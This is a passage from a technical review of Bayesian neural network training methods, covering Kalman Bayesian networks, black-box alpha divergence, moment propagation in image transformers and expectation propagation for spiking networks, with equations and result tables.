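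The full-width network had the worst log-likelihood in the table, which is disappointing for a method meant to represent uncertainty. Nguyen and Goulet point to the single noise level that TAGI assumes for all inputs. Their training schedule may also contribute, because it multiplies the assumed noise standard deviation by 0.975 after every pass, so later passes count as stronger evidence. In a linear model, 50 such passes would weight each example as if it had been seen more than 200 times at the starting noise level.

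### Kalman Bayesian neural networks

Kalman Bayesian neural networks (KBNNs) extend Huber's closed-form learning rule for a single neuron to several layers. They update beliefs backwards through the network as TAGI does, but improve on it by using the exact mean and variance of the rectified signal in the forward pass, as PBP does, and by keeping a full covariance matrix for each neuron's incoming weights. For a layer of 50 neurons with 51 inputs each, these matrices have 66,300 distinct entries, compared with 2,550 variances in TAGI or PBP.

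On the one-neuron network from the PBP example, KBNN's different backward pass gives more accurate posterior means. The exact means are about 1.18 for the output weight and 0.84 for the incoming weight. PBP gives 1.06 and 0.16, while the KBNN rules give 1.17 and 0.44. The KBNN rules do slightly worse on the output weight's variance, giving 0.44 compared with PBP's 0.41 and an exact value of 0.27. One tiny network cannot establish which method is better in general, but PBP's extra term is clearly not always an improvement.

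In 2025, Amirkhanian, Walker and colleagues, in *Bridging Bayesian Inference and Neural Network Training*, proved that KBNN training is equivalent to a much older technique called statistical linearisation. This replaces a nonlinear function z = φ(a) with a straight line plus Gaussian noise:

z ≈ A a + b, where A = Cov(a, z)/Var(a)

The mean and variance of b are chosen so that z keeps its correct mean and variance. For a rectified linear unit whose pre-activation is distributed as N(−0.1, 1), A is 0.46, even though the unit's slope at the mean is zero. Because A is not zero, information about the target can still reach the weights behind this neuron.

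Once every layer is linearised this way, the network's output is a linear function of all its weights plus noise, so an ordinary Kalman filter can update the weights. The theorem is that the filter's new means and covariances are exactly those of the KBNN. An earlier proof covered only a single neuron.

The result lets researchers apply other tools from Kalman filtering to network training. It doesn't bound the linearisation error, so it doesn't show how close a KBNN comes to the true posterior. Amirkhanian and colleagues class TAGI and KBNNs as Bayesian filtering and PBP as a variant of EP, which clarifies the methods' ancestry.

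### Black-box alpha

Black-box alpha descends directly from EP, and it shares its first author with PBP. Hernández-Lobato, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Black-Box α-Divergence Minimization*, kept the idea of sites but dropped both moment propagation and the step-by-step updates. They started from a family of divergences with one parameter, α:

D_α(p ‖ q) = [ 1 − ∫ p(w)^α q(w)^{1−α} dw ] / [ α(1 − α) ]

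As α approaches 1, the α-divergence becomes KL(p ‖ q), the direction EP uses, and as α approaches 0, it becomes KL(q ‖ p), the direction VI uses.

An existing extension of EP, power EP, minimises such a divergence for one example at a time and stores a site for each. Black-box alpha makes all the sites equal, as stochastic EP does, so that q(w) ∝ p(w) f(w)^N. But it puts this restriction into power EP's energy function, where stochastic EP puts it into the updates. The result is an ordinary loss to minimise:

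loss = log C_prior − log C_q − (1/α) Σ log E_q[ (tₙ(w)/f(w))^α ]

Here tₙ is the likelihood of example n, and C_prior and C_q are the constants that normalise the prior and q.

The parameter α determines how much the loss penalises weights that explain an example badly. For instance, q might put equal probability on two settings of the weights, under which an example's label has probability 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. If we ignore f, the example contributes the logarithm of the average probability, log 0.5 = −0.69, when α = 1. It contributes −0.92 when α = 0.5, and its contribution approaches the average of the logarithms, −1.20, as α approaches 0. A small α therefore pushes q towards weights that all explain the data well, and a large α allows more variety.

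In a neural network the average over q has no closed form, so the algorithm estimates it from a few random draws of the weights, much as Bayes by Backprop does. It can also use mini-batches, since the loss is a sum over examples. These two features remove most of the obstacles PBP faced. Repeated passes cause no double counting because the loss includes each example once.

With α = 1, the method is similar but not identical to EP. At a solution, the moments of q equal the average of the tilted distributions' moments, whereas stochastic EP averages precisions. Hernández-Lobato and colleagues acknowledge that averaging moments causes a bias even in simple models.

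The bias can be large. In the linear model with 100 examples, the exact posterior standard deviation is 0.0995, and stochastic EP converges to it. If the targets vary by as much as the assumed noise, black-box alpha also gives 0.0995 as α approaches 0, but it gives 0.140 for α = 0.5 and 0.322 for α = 1. At α = 1, the precision in this example grows only with the square root of the number of examples, so the solution does not approach that of power EP as the data grow, contrary to what Hernández-Lobato and colleagues expected.

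A belief that is too wide can still predict well, particularly if the model is wrong in other ways. In their tests on linear classifiers and neural networks, α = 0.5 usually predicted better than α = 1 or values near 0. They note that the best value depends on the application, so α must be tuned. *Adversarial α-divergence Minimization for Bayesian Approximate Inference* (2019) identifies another limitation. Tying the sites together requires q to belong to an exponential family, such as the Gaussians, which rules out more flexible shapes.

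### Moment propagation only for prediction

VI methods such as IVON can train a factorised Gaussian on large networks, but predicting with it normally takes many forward passes with sampled weights. PBP's moment-propagating forward pass can replace these with a single pass. Deterministic VI already uses moment propagation during training, but the methods discussed here mainly use it after training, so most of the learning doesn't depend on its approximation.

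One descendant is the probabilistic forward pass of Klein and colleagues, who describe PBP's propagation as closely related to theirs. Before fine-tuning, they had to multiply the transferred variances by a constant (0.4 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10), because the uncertainty estimates were otherwise poor.

Klein and colleagues tested how well the uncertainty separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers, a kind of image absent from the training data. A score of 100 means perfect separation and 50 means guessing. The sampled network scored 89.2 and the moment-propagating one 95.9. This comparison somewhat favors moment propagation, because they chose the constant by its performance at detecting unfamiliar images. On the harder CINIC-10, sampling did better, scoring 86.2 against 78.3 for moment propagation.

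The gain in speed depends on how many images the device processes at once. On one small processor, a single moment-propagation pass through a fully connected network was 3,936 times as fast as 30 samples for one image, and 150 times as fast for a batch of 100. For ResNet-18, the figures were 38 and 2.2. Moment propagation is therefore most useful for devices that must respond to one input at a time. Even there, *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* found that an ensemble of last layers on one shared network ran faster than every other method it tested.

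### Variance propagation in transformers

Wieczorek and colleagues extended the approach to transformers in June 2026 with calibrated variance propagation (CVP), which starts from networks trained with IVON. CVP uses PBP's rule for weighted sums and exact moments for the nonlinear functions. For attention, it computes the attention weights from the means alone, then propagates the variance through the values being weighted.

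Layer normalisation needed a new rule, because the spread it divides by is itself uncertain. For a layer with D signals, CVP replaces the squared spread with its expected value:

E[s²] = s²(means) + (1 − 1/D) × average variance of the signals

If the means have a spread of 1 and every signal also has a variance of 1, the expected value is close to 2. The normalised means are then about 29 per cent smaller than in a network that ignores the variances. Earlier work linearised this step, which leaves the means unchanged.

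CVP keeps only variances to save memory. A standard image transformer splits a picture into 196 patches and describes each with 768 numbers, so one layer's signals for one picture contain 150,528 numbers and take up 0.6 MB at 4 bytes each. Storing a full covariance matrix within each patch would raise this to about 460 MB, and adding covariances between patches would raise it to about 90 GB. Storing only the variances doubles the memory, and CVP's fitted constants are meant to correct the errors from leaving out the covariances.

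The table compares CVP with three alternatives. The mean network ignores the weight variances, and temperature scaling adjusts the mean network's confidence with one fitted number. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of inputs the model could answer while keeping its error rate on those inputs below 0.5 per cent, so higher is better. The second is the calibration error in per cent.

| Task and network | Mean network | Temperature scaling | Four samples | CVP |
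|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 7.1 / 3.48 | 10.2 / 1.34 | 10.3 / 1.60 | 10.8 / 1.40 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-Base | 39.2 / 4.64 | 37.4 / 2.80 | 44.9 / 1.99 | 45.1 / 1.91 |
| Visual reasoning, BEiT-3 | 8.5 / 5.92 | 8.5 / 1.21 | 14.0 / 3.93 | 14.6 / 1.27 |
| Questions about images, BEiT-3 | 13.8 / 3.83 | 13.8 / 3.74 | 15.6 / 2.15 | 17.3 / 3.17 |
| Questions about images, ViLT | 2.4 / 7.72 | 2.5 / 7.68 | 10.5 / 2.06 | 10.8 / 3.69 |

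CVP took 2.2 to 2.9 times as long as one sampled pass, so it was faster than four samples. It also answered at least as many inputs, though most of its leads over four samples on that measure are within the margin of error. Calibration alone is a weaker reason to use CVP, because temperature scaling takes almost no computation and did slightly better on two of the five tasks. But CVP improved the choice of which inputs to leave unanswered, which temperature scaling seldom did.

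Wieczorek and colleagues have not yet tested the method on models that generate text.

### Expectation propagation for spiking networks

Researchers have also returned to EP to train spiking networks, in which a neuron outputs 1 if its pre-activation is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. As in binarized networks, backpropagation needs a substitute slope for this function.

EP needs only averages. If a neuron's pre-activation is N(0.5, 1) and the threshold is zero, the neuron fires with probability 0.69, which changes smoothly with the mean. Information can also flow backwards without a derivative. If the later layers imply that a neuron with pre-activation N(0, 1) fired, the pre-activation must be positive, so its mean becomes 0.80 and its variance 0.36.

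EBP had already used this for threshold neurons, one example at a time. Yao, McLaughlin and Altmann (2025), in *Training of Spiking Neural Networks with Expectation-Propagation*, wanted to process examples in batches and go through the data repeatedly. They argue that PBP was designed for neither and that its uncertainty estimates are therefore unreliable. Their method sends Gaussian and binary messages forwards and backwards through the network for one batch. It then combines the batches using stochastic EP, which represents each batch's contribution by the same average site. This avoids double counting without storing a separate message for each batch.

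As with earlier EP, convergence is not guaranteed, and variances tended to become negative in parts of the network that rarely fired, so the researchers damped the updates and put limits on the sites.

The experiments used single-layer networks on MNIST. The networks had real or binary weights, and their neurons either had hard thresholds or fired at random with a probability given by a smooth function. The table shows accuracy on test images.

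| Training images | Gradient training, real weights, threshold | EP, real, threshold | EP, real, random | EP, binary, threshold | EP, binary, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 76% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 86% | 87% | 86% | 86% |

EP was nearly as accurate as gradient training, usually in fewer passes, and using binary weights reduced accuracy only a little with 10,000 images. The comparison slightly favours gradient training, because the researchers stopped it when its error on the test images began to rise. Adding a hidden layer of 120 neurons did not help. With that layer and 1,000 images, EP reached 83 per cent accuracy and gradient training reached 85 per cent.

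On a regression task with 600 examples and gaps in the training inputs, EP had the lower test error, at 0.040 compared with 0.046. Without random spikes in the inputs, the errors were 0.026 and 0.071. Yao, McLaughlin and Altmann judged from plots that the uncertainty in the gaps was reasonable.

These networks are small even compared with the one EBP trained ten years earlier, which had two hidden layers of 800 neurons and used all 60,000 MNIST images. All the tests also used a single time step, so the method has not yet been tested on learning from spike timing, which distinguishes spiking networks from other networks of threshold neurons.
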